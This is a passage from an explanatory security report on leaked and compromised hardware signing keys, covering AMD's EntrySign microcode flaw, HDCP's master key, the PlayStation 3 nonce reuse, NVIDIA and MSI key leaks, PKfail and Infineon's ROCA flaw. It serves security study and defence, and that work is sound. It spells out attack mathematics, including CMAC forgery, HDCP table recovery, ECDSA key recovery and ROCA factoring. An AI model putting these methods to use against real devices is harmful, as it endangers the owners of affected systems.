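A thief who forges a certificate can read only what people send to the fake machine afterwards. The thief cannot decrypt the memory of a virtual machine that is already running, because AMD's chip uses its own random number generator to make a new memory key for each virtual machine, and that key never leaves the Secure Processor unencrypted. The thief cannot decrypt recorded traffic either, because the honest virtual machine generated the key pair that received the secrets without using the certificate keys.

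Model weights are less protected than conversations because a company normally encrypts its weights once and releases the same decryption key each time a server starts. A thief who obtains that key today can decrypt weights they copied a year ago.

A stolen firmware or microcode signing key would allow more than a stolen certificate key. AMD lets operators replace SNP firmware and microcode without a restart, so a thief with the matching signing key and control of the host could load altered code beneath a virtual machine that had already passed attestation. Buhren and colleagues built altered firmware for Naples by exploiting a flaw, without a stolen key. Their firmware ignored the customer's ban on debugging, which let the hypervisor read and write the virtual machine's memory unencrypted.

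Stolen AMD seeds could also expose old files. A virtual machine can encrypt its storage with a key that the chip derives from the VCEK's secrets. Someone with the chip's seeds and the other inputs to the derivation should be able to calculate that key and decrypt any of the files they have. On older SEV systems that allow migration, a fake server with a forged certificate could receive a running virtual machine, just as one with an extracted key could.

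### EntrySign

The closest real case to a stolen signing key in these systems is EntrySign, a flaw in how AMD's processors check microcode. Five Google researchers found that, without AMD's key, they could produce patches the processors would accept.

Google told AMD about a flaw in its microcode signature verification on 25 September 2024. AMD sent its customers a fix in December, and the two companies planned to keep the flaw secret until February. In January the motherboard maker ASUS listed the fix on a download page, where Tavis Ormandy, one of the five researchers who found the flaw, noticed it. Google published its advisory on 3 February, and Solar Designer (2025) reproduced it in a message to the oss-security mailing list titled *Re: AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*.

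A microcode patch contains a public key and a signature. The processor hashes the public key and compares the result with the expected value for AMD's key, then hashes the contents of the patch and checks the signature against that hash. For both hashes, AMD had used AES-CMAC, which is a message authentication code, not a hash function. Two parties who share a secret key can use such a code to detect changes to their messages, but it offers no protection against someone who has the key.

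CMAC works through a message one block at a time. With *K* for the key, *m(i)* for the current block, *E* for AES encryption and ⊕ for combining two values bit by bit, each step before the last computes

c(i) = E(K, c(i−1) ⊕ m(i))

An attacker who knows *K* can write whatever they like and then add one block that brings the calculation back to the value *t* it had in the genuine message:

m(i) = D(K, t) ⊕ c(i−1)

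*D* is AES decryption. If the rest of the message is the same, the final result is too. A proper hash function has no key and does not allow this shortcut.

Every chip that checks these patches has to contain the same key, so extracting it from one processor would have been enough. The researchers extracted it from an old Zen 1 chip and recognised it. According to the Google write-up that Solar Designer quoted in March, it was the example key printed in an appendix of the US government standard that defines CMAC, and AMD had reused it until at least Zen 4. The researchers could then make new public keys with the same CMAC value as AMD's, and malicious patches with the same signature as a genuine one.

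To load a forged microcode patch, an attacker needs administrator control of the host, outside any virtual machine. Cloud operators have this control, and SEV-SNP is meant to protect against them. Google demonstrated forged patches on Zen 1 to Zen 4, and AMD added Zen 5 to its list of affected products in April 2025. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-7033, March 2025* (2025) warns that malicious microcode can also compromise a server's most privileged system code, even if the server doesn't run confidential virtual machines.

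Google's test patch made the processor's random number instruction always return 4, but marked the number as invalid so that correctly written software would discard it. A malicious version could leave out the mark. If the company's virtual machine relied on that instruction alone to generate its fresh key pair, the operator could work out the private key and decrypt the key server's reply. The attestation report would be accurate, but it would not describe the microcode's behaviour.

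AMD's fix replaced CMAC with a secure hash function. New Secure Processor firmware installs the new check before the main cores can load a tampered patch, so the SVN of the SNP firmware shows whether a machine has the fix. AMD's bulletin SB-3019 gives the minimum SVN as 24 for Milan and 23 for Genoa. The later Fabricked fix has higher minimums for both, so a key server that enforces them also rejects machines without the CMAC fix. For Turin, the bulletin gives a firmware version, 1.55.59, but no SVN. Naples and Rome also received fixes, but their signing keys do not change with the firmware version, so a signature cannot prove which firmware is running.

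Requiring a minimum version works here because microcode runs on the main cores, while the seeds stay in the Secure Processor. An operator with forged microcode cannot sign as SNP firmware 24 on a machine that has only 23, unless the machine is a Milan whose root seed has been extracted. If someone had stolen the signing key for the Secure Processor's firmware, they could have chosen the version number, and no minimum would have kept them out. Because AMD's private key was still secret, AMD only needed to repair the signature check. After a theft, it would have had to replace the key in every chip.

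Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* reported that the company had patched its servers and had found no evidence of exploitation, and told customers how to confirm the fix from their attestation reports. Other operators have had more trouble because, as Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (April 2026) explains, a full repair needs new motherboard firmware from the server's manufacturer. A machine without it cannot verify the new signature format, so it can't load AMD's newer microcode. Updated Linux kernels fall back to the last compatible microcode release, from October 2025, and the machine also misses later microcode fixes.

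Since version 6.14, the Linux kernel has also checked AMD microcode patches itself, loading only those whose SHA-256 hashes are on a list of known releases. This protects a server's owner from an intruder with a forged patch, but it does not protect a cloud customer from a dishonest operator, who can run a kernel without the list.

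## Leaked master and signing keys in consumer devices and PCs

Keys comparable in power to an attestation root key have leaked elsewhere in the electronics industry. One of them could generate the secret keys of every device in a video copy-protection system. Others signed game-console software, Windows drivers and the firmware that starts a PC. Some of the companies affected could replace the leaked key, while others had already sold machines with the key built in.

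### HDCP: a master key computed from retail hardware

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) encrypts video on the cable between a player or computer and a screen. It also lets each device check that the other has a licence, so that an unlicensed recorder cannot join the connection. Intel developed the scheme, and a central authority issues the keys.

Every licensed device has a public number, which it sends to whatever it connects to, and a private key made up of 40 secret numbers. The authority computes the private key from the public number and a master key, a table of 40 rows and 40 columns that nobody else should have. Princeton CITP's *Making and Breaking HDCP Handshakes*, a post from the university's technology policy centre, works through an example with four secret numbers per device instead of 40. The following master table produces the keys in that example:

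| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| Row 2 | 7 | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| Row 4 | 6 | 1 | 13 | 4 |

A device's public number selects some of the rows, and its private key is the sum of those rows. Suppose a player's public number selects rows 1 and 2, and a screen's selects rows 2 and 4. Their private keys are then

player: (19, 7, 3, 6) + (7, 12, 9, 1) = (26, 19, 12, 7)

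screen: (7, 12, 9, 1) + (6, 1, 13, 4) = (13, 13, 22, 5)

When the two connect, they exchange public numbers. The screen's public number is "2 and 4", so the player adds the second and fourth numbers of its key, 19 + 7. The screen adds the first and second numbers of its key, 13 + 13. Both get 26, which they use as a shared secret to encrypt the video. The results agree because both devices add up the same four cells of the table, where rows 1 and 2 cross columns 2 and 4. The screen adds their mirror images across the diagonal, which are equal. An eavesdropper who sees only the public numbers cannot work out the sum.

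The weakness is that every private key is a simple sum of rows, so a few private keys are enough to recover the rows. Suppose someone extracts the player's key and the keys of two more devices, one that uses rows 1 and 3 and one that uses rows 2 and 3. Adding the first two keys and subtracting the third gives

(26, 19, 12, 7) + (22, 16, 5, 19) − (10, 21, 11, 14) = (38, 14, 6, 12)

This is twice row 1, so row 1 is (19, 7, 3, 6). Subtracting row 1 from the player's key gives row 2, and similar steps give the remaining rows. Anyone with the table can then compute a valid private key for a device that the authority never licensed. For example, rows 1 and 4 give the key (25, 8, 16, 10).

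The real system works the same way with larger numbers. Each public number selects exactly 20 of the 40 rows, and each cell holds a 56-bit number. Players add rows and screens add columns, so the real table does not have to be symmetric.

Researchers described this attack in 2001, long before anyone carried it out. *A Cryptanalysis of the High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection System*, by Crosby, Goldberg and colleagues, showed that 40 suitable pairs of public numbers and private keys are enough to recover the master table within seconds on a desktop computer. In simulations, 50 randomly chosen public numbers almost always included 40 suitable ones. An attacker did not have to break open devices, because a manufacturer could buy 10,000 key pairs for $16,000. The authority, they wrote, "sells a large portion of its master secret to every HDCP licensee". HDCP's designers had invented their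 own cryptography because they wanted a circuit of fewer than 10,000 logic gates.

In September 2010 someone posted the master table on Pastebin, a public text-sharing site. Dark Reading's *Intel Confirms HDCP Encryption Key Leak* reported that Intel had found it genuine. Intel did not know at first whether an insider had leaked it or an outsider had computed it. The people responsible, segher and Wanda (2024), described how they had done it in *The Master Key*, a talk at a hacker conference.

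The group had begun with seven to nine key pairs found in firmware updates for consumer devices, and took the rest from NVIDIA graphics cards. Each card stored its HDCP key encrypted in a small memory chip, and a security coprocessor in the GPU decrypted it at startup with secrets that were the same in all GPUs. The coprocessor did not let ordinary software read those secrets, but did let it combine them with other values. To learn each bit of a secret, the group isolated it, combined it with the authentication code of a genuine NVIDIA program, and tried to start the program. If the program ran, the code had not changed, so the bit was 0.

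A member of the group bought about 45 cards from an online shop. The shop later refunded them at their price on the day of return, so the group made a profit. NVIDIA had already fixed the flaws in its next design, so the method worked only on a narrow range of chips.

The leak affected every device that used the first version of HDCP, and the authority could not withdraw the master key without replacing them all. The second version is a separate protocol. The authority can revoke a device whose private key has leaked by putting its public number on a list, but Crosby and colleagues had pointed out that this is useless against someone with the master table, who can keep generating numbers that are not on the list. Intel told reporters that several hundred licensees would go on using the system and that it could sue anyone who sold a circumvention device, according to TechSpot's *Leaked HDCP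 master key is real but it's no big deal*. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* also predicted little change for consumers, because mainstream manufacturers would keep buying licences.

The chipmakers' certificates do not have HDCP's mathematical weakness. An attacker who extracted the signing keys of a thousand AMD processors could impersonate those chips but would learn nothing about AMD's root key. The HDCP table is more like a vendor's store of device secrets, or the seeds stolen from RSA, because anyone who copies it can compute the keys of other people's devices.

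### PlayStation 3: a random number used twice

Sony's signing key for the PlayStation 3 also leaked without a break-in at the company. Sony signed the console's software with ECDSA, whose signatures satisfy the equation that TEE.fail exploited, s = k⁻¹ (z + r·d) mod n, where *z* is the message's hash and *d* is the private key. The signer must choose a new secret number *k* for each signature, but Sony reused the same one.

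Because *r* depends only on *k*, two such signatures have the same *r*, which makes the mistake easy to spot. Subtracting one signature's equation from the other's removes the private key, and what remains gives *k* and then *d*:

k = (z₁ − z₂) / (s₁ − s₂) mod n

d = (s₁·k − z₁) / r mod n

Everything on the right of the first line is available to anyone who has the two signed files.

bushing, marcan and colleagues (2010), in *Console Hacking 2010*, presented this on 29 December 2010. They belonged to a group called fail0verflow, whose member segher had found the repeated number and had also worked on the HDCP key. Sony encrypted the signatures along with the software, so the group first needed the decryption keys. They got them through the console's revocation list, which Sony could use to block software it no longer trusted. A program that loaded the list copied as many bytes as a field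 in the list specified, without checking that they would fit. A list with a false length therefore overwrote the program's own code.

Four days later George Hotz, a hacker known as GeoHot, published what SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011) called the console's root key. Anyone with the key could sign any program so that the console would accept it as Sony's. Sony had sold more than 35 million consoles by then.

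Sony could not completely revoke the key on those consoles. A PlayStation 3 starts by running a sequence of programs, each of which checks the next. According to a list in the group's talk, Sony could neither update nor revoke two of the loaders, including the first in the sequence. Sony could update the hypervisor but, under its own specification, could not revoke old versions. The group concluded that this chain of checks was broken for every console already sold.

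Repeated random numbers have turned up in other products since. *Randomness of random in Cisco ASA*, by researchers at ANSSI and the company CryptoExperts, examined more than 313,000 certificates that Cisco's security appliances had generated for themselves and found about 82,000 duplicate ECDSA random numbers. If a chip repeated a random number when signing two attestation reports, anyone who had both reports could compute its signing key.

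Around the start of 2026, hackers published what they said were the keys in the PlayStation 5's boot ROM. According to Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked*, Sony builds these keys into the processor and could change them only in consoles it has not yet made. If genuine, the keys would let people decrypt and study the program that starts the console. That is less serious than a leaked signing key, but it could help someone find further flaws.

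### NVIDIA: expired certificates that Windows accepted

In early 2022 a group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's internal systems and claimed to have taken about a terabyte of data. It published about 20 gigabytes, including two code-signing certificates and the private keys NVIDIA had used to sign Windows programs and drivers. Windows runs drivers with more privilege than ordinary programs, so it normally refuses to load one without an acceptable signature.

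HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reported that both certificates had expired, with one valid from 2011 to 2014 and the other from 2015 to 2018. Malware signed with them still appeared one day after the leak, according to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*.

The malware was useful because Windows accepted drivers signed with expired certificates, as long as the certificate was issued before 29 July 2015 and chained to an approved authority. Microsoft presumably made this exception to keep old hardware working. Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) notes that it covered the certificate that expired in 2014. For certificates issued after that date in 2015, Windows also required a trusted timestamp showing that the driver was signed before the certificate expired.

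The authority that issued a code-signing certificate can revoke it after a leak, which is not possible with HDCP's master key. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* later described NVIDIA's leaked certificates as revoked. Revocation did not protect every PC, because some of Windows' security checks ignored both revocation and expiry, according to *Nvidia hackers release code-signing certificates that malware can abuse*. Later versions of Windows 10 were safer if Secure Boot was on, because they then required drivers to have a stricter type of certificate than NVIDIA's. The leak therefore mainly threatened older Windows systems, whatever brand of graphics card they had, and nobody has published a count of the systems at risk.

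In attestation, too, expiry dates help only if verifiers check them. A verifier that does not would still accept a table signed with Intel's expired TCB signing key, and the short life of NVIDIA's token certificates helps only if the relying party enforces it.

### MSI and Intel Boot Guard

The next theft included keys that machines check before Windows starts. Intel Boot Guard is meant to stop a PC or server from running altered motherboard firmware. The machine first runs a small program signed by Intel, which compares a hash of the manufacturer's key with a value in the machine's fuses, then uses a chain of two signed files to verify the first block of the firmware. The manufacturer chooses the key and writes its hash into the fuses, so Boot Guard depends on every manufacturer keeping its private keys safe.

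In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message attacked MSI, a maker of motherboards and laptops, and stole 1.5 terabytes of data, including source code and private keys. The group demanded $4 million and began publishing the data when MSI did not pay, according to Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*. *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (2025), by Matrosov and Pagani of the firmware security company Binarly, counts the products that each kind of key affected.

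- Four Boot Guard keys affected 116 MSI devices.
- Another 27 keys, which sign firmware images, affected 57 MSI products.
- A key that Intel supplies for manufacturers' use affected 14 devices from several companies.

Intel pointed out that MSI had generated the Boot Guard keys, as DecryptedTech's *Intel investigating MSI data breach and private code signing key theft* reported. Intel also published guidance on how manufacturers should use such keys. Binarly replied in *Dissecting Intel's explanation of key usage in integrated firmware images (IFWI)* that good documentation does not help if nobody checks whether shipped products follow it. Its point is supported by the Boot Guard keys that manufacturers leaked both before and after the MSI leak.

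| Source of the leak | How the keys got out | Boot Guard private keys | What Binarly found using them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC/FC, which makes computers for Lenovo (October 2022) | A public repository on the code-sharing site GitHub | 5 | 47 Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel products, counting one further key of another type |
| MSI (April 2023) | Ransomware attack | 4 | 116 MSI devices |
| Clevo, which makes laptops for other brands (2025) | A firmware update package | 2 | 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices |

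Clevo itself released the private keys in an update package, along with user manuals and internal tools. Thierry Laurion, an outside developer, noticed the keys, some copies of which were in unencrypted files. CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025), a notice from a US centre that coordinates reports of security flaws, warns that the keys may also affect other brands that use Clevo's firmware. Clevo had reportedly removed the package, but by October 2025 it had not announced a remedy for the affected machines.

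A manufacturer may be unable to replace a leaked key. Once it has written the key's hash into a machine's fuses, the machine will not accept a different key, so any firmware update must be signed with the leaked one, which anyone can now download. Matrosov and Pagani found that some firmware released in 2025 still used keys from the earlier leaks.

The leaked keys remove an obstacle to planting firmware on someone else's machine, where it would run before the operating system and most security software. An attacker still needs a way to write to the machine's flash memory, either physically or through a privileged update program. The leaked keys do not sign SGX or TDX quotes, so an attacker cannot use them to forge attestation.

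### PKfail: a test key in finished products

Later in the startup sequence, Secure Boot, a feature of the UEFI standard for the firmware that starts modern PCs, checks the programs that the firmware loads, such as the Windows boot program. Secure Boot has a list of approved signers, a second list of keys that can change the first, and a Platform Key that controls the second list. Someone with the private half of the Platform Key and control of the PC can add their own key and then sign malware that starts before the operating system. Such malware may survive reinstalling the operating system.

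Each manufacturer should generate its own Platform Key, but most build their firmware from code supplied by a specialist such as American Megatrends (AMI). AMI's code came with a sample Platform Key for testing, whose certificate was named "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". Binarly's *PKfail* reported in July 2024 that many manufacturers had shipped products without replacing the test key. Secure Boot does not interpret a certificate's name, so the warning had no technical effect.

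In January 2023 someone published the private half of one of these test keys in a GitHub repository, along with other private keys and firmware code from AMI and the hardware manufacturer AAeon. The repository stayed online until a copyright complaint in June. Only a four-character password protected the key file, according to TechSpot's *Secure Boot rendered useless*.

Binarly first counted almost 900 device models with untrusted keys, 22 keys in all, in firmware released between May 2012 and June 2024, according to TechRadar's *Secure Boot has a major security issue*. Not all of these models used the leaked key. Matrosov and Pagani later counted 364 products with that key, from seven companies including Acer, Dell, Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. Another test key appeared in 483 products. No leak of its private half is on record, but AMI had given test keys to many customers, any of whom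 could have lost or misused them.

Binarly also opened a website where people could upload firmware and check it. The results have grown since:

| Date | Images uploaded | With an untrusted key | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 10,095 | 791 | 8% |
| October 2025 | 13,125 | 1,380 | 11% |

People who suspect their own machine are more likely to upload its firmware, so the rise does not show that the problem was spreading. Pagani (2024), in *PKfail Two Months Later*, found the keys in uploads from medical devices, cash machines, enterprise servers and voting machines. Pagani also found 61 images with a 2011 test key from Insyde, another firmware supplier. Binarly had previously seen this key only in old products, but some of these images came from devices then on sale.

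Companies in the supply chain responded differently. AMI said in CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) that it provides test keys for development, not production. Intel said that it no longer supported its affected products, and Supermicro said that it had fixed the problem in its latest firmware. Phoenix, a competitor of AMI, said that all independent firmware vendors had seen customers ship test keys "at one time or another".

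Unlike a Boot Guard hash, the Platform Key is in rewritable storage, so manufacturers can replace it with a firmware update. Microsoft and partners also released a tool that replaces it. The owner or manufacturer still has to act on each machine, and a model that no longer gets updates may keep the test key permanently. Matrosov and Pagani found almost no firmware from 2025 with the problem. Manufacturers that have proper Platform Keys will need them for the planned replacement of Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates.

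It is less clear how many keys a manufacturer should have. Between 2021 and 2025, Lenovo's firmware contained 178 different Platform Keys and HP's only three. Having fewer keys makes them easier to guard, but a leak of any one exposes a larger share of the manufacturer's products. Intel's single attestation root and AMD's separate roots reflect the same trade-off.

Test keys are also present in server hardware. Matrosov and Pagani found that some Supermicro servers started their remote management controller with code signed by a key labelled "DO NOT TRUST". The 2026 software attack on Milan can be carried out through this controller. Supermicro rejected the report, saying that the key had not leaked and had the same protection as its production keys. In May 2025 its newest firmware for those servers still used the key. AMD's microcode check had a related fault because it relied on an example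 key from a published standard.

### Keys further down the supply chain

Intel designed Boot Guard and AMI wrote much of the firmware in the PKfail case, but the private keys leaked through MSI, LC/FC, Clevo and the AAeon repository. Companies like these assemble products from other firms' parts and need their signing keys whenever they release an update. Matrosov and Pagani found that these companies often stored private keys unencrypted or behind easily guessed passwords, and recommended hardware security modules instead.

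Fewer parties appear to hold the chipmakers' attestation keys. Server manufacturers do not receive a key that could certify an Intel or AMD processor. NVIDIA's factory intermediates are closer to the PC industry's arrangement, and would be at risk if a factory were as careless with them as Clevo was with its Boot Guard keys.

These five cases are public because someone chose to publish a key or the way to obtain it. Lapsus$ and Money Message published stolen files as part of extortion attempts, and the hackers behind the HDCP and PlayStation 3 keys wanted people to use them. A thief who planned to forge attestation reports would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The lack of known attestation key thefts from Intel, AMD or NVIDIA is therefore only limited evidence that none has happened.

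If a chipmaker's private key leaked, how much the chipmaker could repair would depend on where the matching public key or its hash is stored. A company can delete a compromised root certificate from its key server and trust a new one. But AMD cannot change the key hash in Milan's boot ROM, so if the matching private key leaked, those chips would always accept firmware signed with it, just as MSI's machines accept firmware signed with the leaked Boot Guard keys.

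## The ROCA flaw in Infineon chips and the replacement of millions of keys

MSI's and Clevo's private keys leaked because somebody copied or published a file. In 2017 five researchers showed that anyone could calculate the private keys of millions of security chips from the matching public keys, without stealing anything or having physical access to the chips. Infineon Technologies, one of the three largest makers of such chips, had supplied the code that generated the keys. Its chips are in identity cards, passports, login tokens and many of the TPMs that computers use for attestation. The researchers named the flaw ROCA, for Return of Coppersmith's Attack.

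ROCA is a real case of the risk that comes with letting chips generate their own keys.

### How the library built its primes

An RSA public key contains a number N, the product of two large secret primes p and q. Anyone who finds p and q can compute the private key. General factoring methods are still too slow to factor a 2048-bit N with well-chosen primes, as Hittmeir (2026) notes in *Private key sieves for improved attacks on RSA*.

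To find a prime, a program usually picks a random number of the right size, tests it, and tries again if it fails. This is slow on a smartcard. Infineon's library probably saved time by building only candidates that no small prime divides. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, found that all its primes have the form

p = k·M + (65537^a mod M)

M is the product of the first few dozen primes or more, and is the same for every key of a given length. For 2048-bit keys it is the product of the 126 primes from 2 to 701. Only k and a are random. Because 65537 is a prime larger than any prime factor of M, none of these primes divides its powers, so none of them divides p.

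This kind of shortcut can be safe. Joye and Paillier published a similar generator in 2006 that starts from a new random number each time and can produce every suitable remainder. Infineon's generator used only powers of 65537, which are a tiny fraction of those remainders.

In a 512-bit key, this method gives each 256-bit prime only about 99 bits of randomness. M accounts for 219 of the prime's bits, which leaves 37 for k, and the choice of a adds about 62. In a 2048-bit key, each 1024-bit prime has about 309 bits of randomness. The chip's random number generator worked properly, but the library used too little of its output.

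Trying every combination of 99 bits would still take far too long. The attack works because the attacker does not have to guess k and can greatly reduce the number of guesses for a.

### Recognising an affected key

The structure of p and q carries over to their product N, which is public. When divided by 11, powers of 65537 leave a remainder of either 10 or 1. Since p and q leave the same remainders as powers of 65537, they each leave 10 or 1, and so does N. When divided by 37, the powers leave only 10, 26 or 1, so N must also leave one of these.

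The remainders of an ordinary key are spread evenly over many more values. The table shows four of the possible checks on a 2048-bit key, with remainders from Bernstein and Lange's *Reconstructing ROCA* (2017) and an earlier note of theirs.

| Divide N by | Possible remainders, ordinary key | Possible remainders, affected key | Ordinary keys that pass by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10 values | 1, 10 | 1 in 5 |
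| 37 | 36 values | 1, 10, 26 | 1 in 12 |
| 97 | 96 values | 1, 35, 36, 61, 62, 96 | 1 in 16 |
| 331 | 330 values | 1, 330 | 1 in 165 |

A key whose modulus N leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 11 is not affected. An ordinary key passes all four checks about once in 158,000 times. The researchers' full test checks whether N is a power of 65537 modulo M, which takes microseconds. For a random 512-bit key, the chance of a false alarm is 2⁻¹⁵⁴. The test flagged all 3 million keys tested from Infineon's library and none of a million keys from OpenSSL.

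The same test helps attackers, who can pick the weak keys out of a large collection before spending any money on factoring.

### From a guess to the factors

If the attacker guesses the correct value of a, they know r, the remainder when p is divided by M. Only k is still unknown, and because it is small, Coppersmith's method can find it without trying every possible value.

In simplified form, the method starts with several formulas in an unknown x whose values at x = k are multiples of p. One is x·M + r, which equals p when x is k, and another is the constant N. Adding or subtracting whole-number multiples of these formulas gives more formulas with the same property. A procedure called lattice reduction searches for a combination with coefficients so small that its value at k must lie between −p and p. The only multiple of p in that range is zero, so k is a solution of an ordinary equation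 that the attacker can solve quickly with standard algebra. The attacker then computes p as k·M + r. If the guess for a was wrong, the result does not divide N, and the attacker tries the next guess.

The method works only if M has at least half as many bits as p, or 512 bits for a 2048-bit key. Infineon's M has 971 bits, and Nemec and colleagues used the surplus to reduce the number of guesses. If p is a power of 65537 modulo M, it is also a power of 65537 modulo any divisor of M, so an attacker can leave some small primes out of M. For 512-bit keys, leaving out the prime 167 divides the number of guesses by 83 and loses only about 7 bits of information about p.

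For 2048-bit keys, this brings the number of guesses down from about 2²⁵⁵ to 2³⁴·²⁹, or 21 billion. Each took 0.212 seconds on one processor core:

2³⁴·²⁹ × 0.212 s ≈ 4.5 × 10⁹ s ≈ 141 years

The guesses are independent of one another, so a thousand cores would finish in about seven weeks.

### What it cost

Nemec and colleagues published these estimates in 2017. They are for the worst case, and the average is half as much.

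| Key length | Time on one core | Rented from Amazon | Electricity only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 1.93 hours | $0.06 | Under $0.01 |
| 1024 bits | 97 days | $76 | $1.78 |
| 2048 bits | 141 years | $40,305 | $944 |
| 3072 bits | 2.8 × 10²⁵ years | Out of reach | Out of reach |
| 4096 bits | 1.3 × 10⁹ years | Out of reach | Out of reach |

The times are for a server processor from 2014, and the rental prices are for a slightly different one. The researchers factored several randomly chosen 512-bit and 1024-bit keys. For 2048 bits, they generated 137,000 keys on an affected card, picked the 24 that their search would reach soonest, and factored each within a week. The 141 years are therefore a simple extrapolation.

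A 3072-bit key is harder to factor than a 4096-bit one because the library used the same M for 3072-bit keys as for 2048-bit keys. M therefore makes up a smaller share of each prime, which leaves the attacker less information to spare.

Others soon made the attack faster. Bernstein and Lange wrote their own attack on 2048-bit keys that was 5–25% faster than the original. A master's thesis at the University of Tartu, *ROCA rünnaku optimiseerimine (CVE-2017-15361)*, used further regularities in keys from affected smartcards to lower the worst case from 140.8 core-years to 35.2 for 90% of keys and to 70.4 for the rest. At 2017 rental prices, 35.2 core-years would cost about $10,000.

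### Eight months of secrecy

Nemec and colleagues found the flaw at the end of January 2017 and told Infineon on 1 February. According to their disclosure page, *ROCA* (2017), they agreed to wait eight months before announcing it. Microsoft, Google and other companies warned about TPMs on 10 October. The researchers went public on 16 October with a free tool for checking keys, but withheld the factoring method for another two weeks.

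The tool's source code revealed much of the method because it contained the permitted remainders. A note on Bernstein's website, cr.yp.to (2017), listed them for 17 small primes on the day the tool was released. The note also included the correct guess that the library restricted p and q in the same way as N. Bernstein and Lange worked out the main ideas within a day and wrote their attack software in less than a week of part-time work.

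They also pointed out that some of the same researchers had published a paper in August 2016 showing that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random. Their "best guess" was that serious attackers had found the flaw years earlier and had been quietly using it. No evidence supports this, but such attacks might leave none, because the calculation takes place entirely on the attacker's computers.

The affected products had passed official evaluations under FIPS 140-2, a US government standard, and Common Criteria, an international scheme. Infineon said that the German security agency BSI had certified its prime-generation function and had found no mathematical weakness. Infineon supplied the library only as compiled code, even for certification. According to Nemec and colleagues, the certification process rewards secrecy by giving extra points when attackers would find the design hard to obtain.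 The researchers had neither the source code nor the compiled code, and worked out the structure from keys exported from the cards. Evaluators could have done the same by generating some keys and checking the remainders after dividing by 11.

### Valid certificates on weak keys

Besides its endorsement key, a TPM holds a storage key that protects data such as disk-encryption secrets. It can also generate attestation keys that sign reports about the software on the computer. In a sample of 41 laptop models, Nemec and colleagues found 10 whose TPMs produced weak keys, including every model introduced in 2013 or later that had an Infineon TPM.

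Someone who factored a TPM's endorsement key could pass off a key pair made on any computer as one inside that TPM, and someone who factored an attestation key could sign false reports directly. In either case, the manufacturer's certificate would still be valid and accurate, since the key belonged to a genuine chip. A verifier that checked the certificate chain, the signature and the revocation list would find nothing wrong until the manufacturer revoked the certificate.

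Unlike TEE.fail, this attack needs no physical access to a server. Factoring a 2048-bit key cost up to $40,000 and requires only the public key, which the machine must reveal to attest. An attacker could therefore target a particular TPM in a guarded data centre and forge attestations that would pass even if the relying party accepted only listed machines. ROCA does not affect AMD's and Intel's chip keys, which use elliptic curves rather than RSA.

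A verifier can protect itself without waiting for the vendor by running the fingerprint test on each RSA key in a certificate chain and rejecting any that match, even if the certificate is valid. Nemec and colleagues ran the test on 173 root certificates that browsers or operating systems accept and on 1,869 intermediates, and found no affected keys. A weak key at that level would have let an attacker forge certificates for anyone.

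Infineon published firmware updates for its TPMs, and Microsoft, Google, HP, Lenovo and Fujitsu released updates or guidance. The firmware updates fixed how the chips generated keys but did not strengthen existing ones, so owners also had to create new keys. A new storage key does not protect old copies of data encrypted under the weak one. A new endorsement key would also need a new certificate from the manufacturer.

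Many smartcards stored the library in read-only memory, so it could not be updated. The researchers suggested generating key pairs outside the chip and importing them, because the chips could safely use properly generated keys. This works for encrypted email but is poorly suited to attestation, where a verifier relies on the private key never having existed outside the chip.

### Estonia's identity cards

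Estonians use their identity cards to log in to nearly 5,000 public and private services, sign documents and vote online. About 800,000 cards, held by more than half the population, contained the flawed library. An attacker could look up a card's public key in Estonia's public directory. Nemec and colleagues sampled the directory and found that 71,417 of 130,152 citizens' keys were weak. All 4,414 keys they checked from e-residents, foreigners with an Estonian digital identity, were weak too.

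Estonia learned of the problem late. Austria had cancelled certificates issued before 9 June 2017 and informed other countries. According to Postimees' *Vulnerability discovered in spring kept quiet*, the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA) decided that the Austrian notice did not concern Estonia's cards. The notice mentioned a weakness in an "asymmetric crypto library". *sec-certs* (2023), a study of security certification, uses the case to show how hard it was to connect such a description to a particular certified chip. Gemalto, which made the cards, maintained that it had notified Estonia in June, but the authorities called its information very vague. They recognised the danger only when the researchers contacted them at the end of August, shortly before local elections with online voting.

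The Estonian government first judged that attacks were too expensive to be a practical threat, estimating €80,000 per card, or €60 billion for all 750,000 cards then counted. According to SecurityWeek, the estimate came from an early version of the attack, which the researchers later improved. Bernstein and Lange called the true cost thousands of times lower. The paper's lowest figure, $944 for electricity, is not that low, but it is still a small fraction of Estonia's estimate. The total for all cards was also irrelevant, since an attacker might want to impersonate only one minister or company director.

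When the researchers announced the flaw on 16 October, the police still saw no reason to suspend certificates, according to RIA's *Study Summary Reveals No New Information Regarding ID Card*. On 3 November, four days after the full paper came out, Estonia suspended 760,000 certificates. The prime minister, Jüri Ratas, said that there were no known cases of identity theft but that the threat had become real. The cards remained valid as physical identification.

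Estonia did not have to replace the cards, because their firmware contained more than one cryptographic library and a software update could switch them to elliptic-curve keys. According to *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by the Estonian technology company Cybernetica, devising this solution was quick, mainly for lack of alternatives. Most of the time went into writing and testing the software, adapting the remote update system and preparing online services for the new keys.

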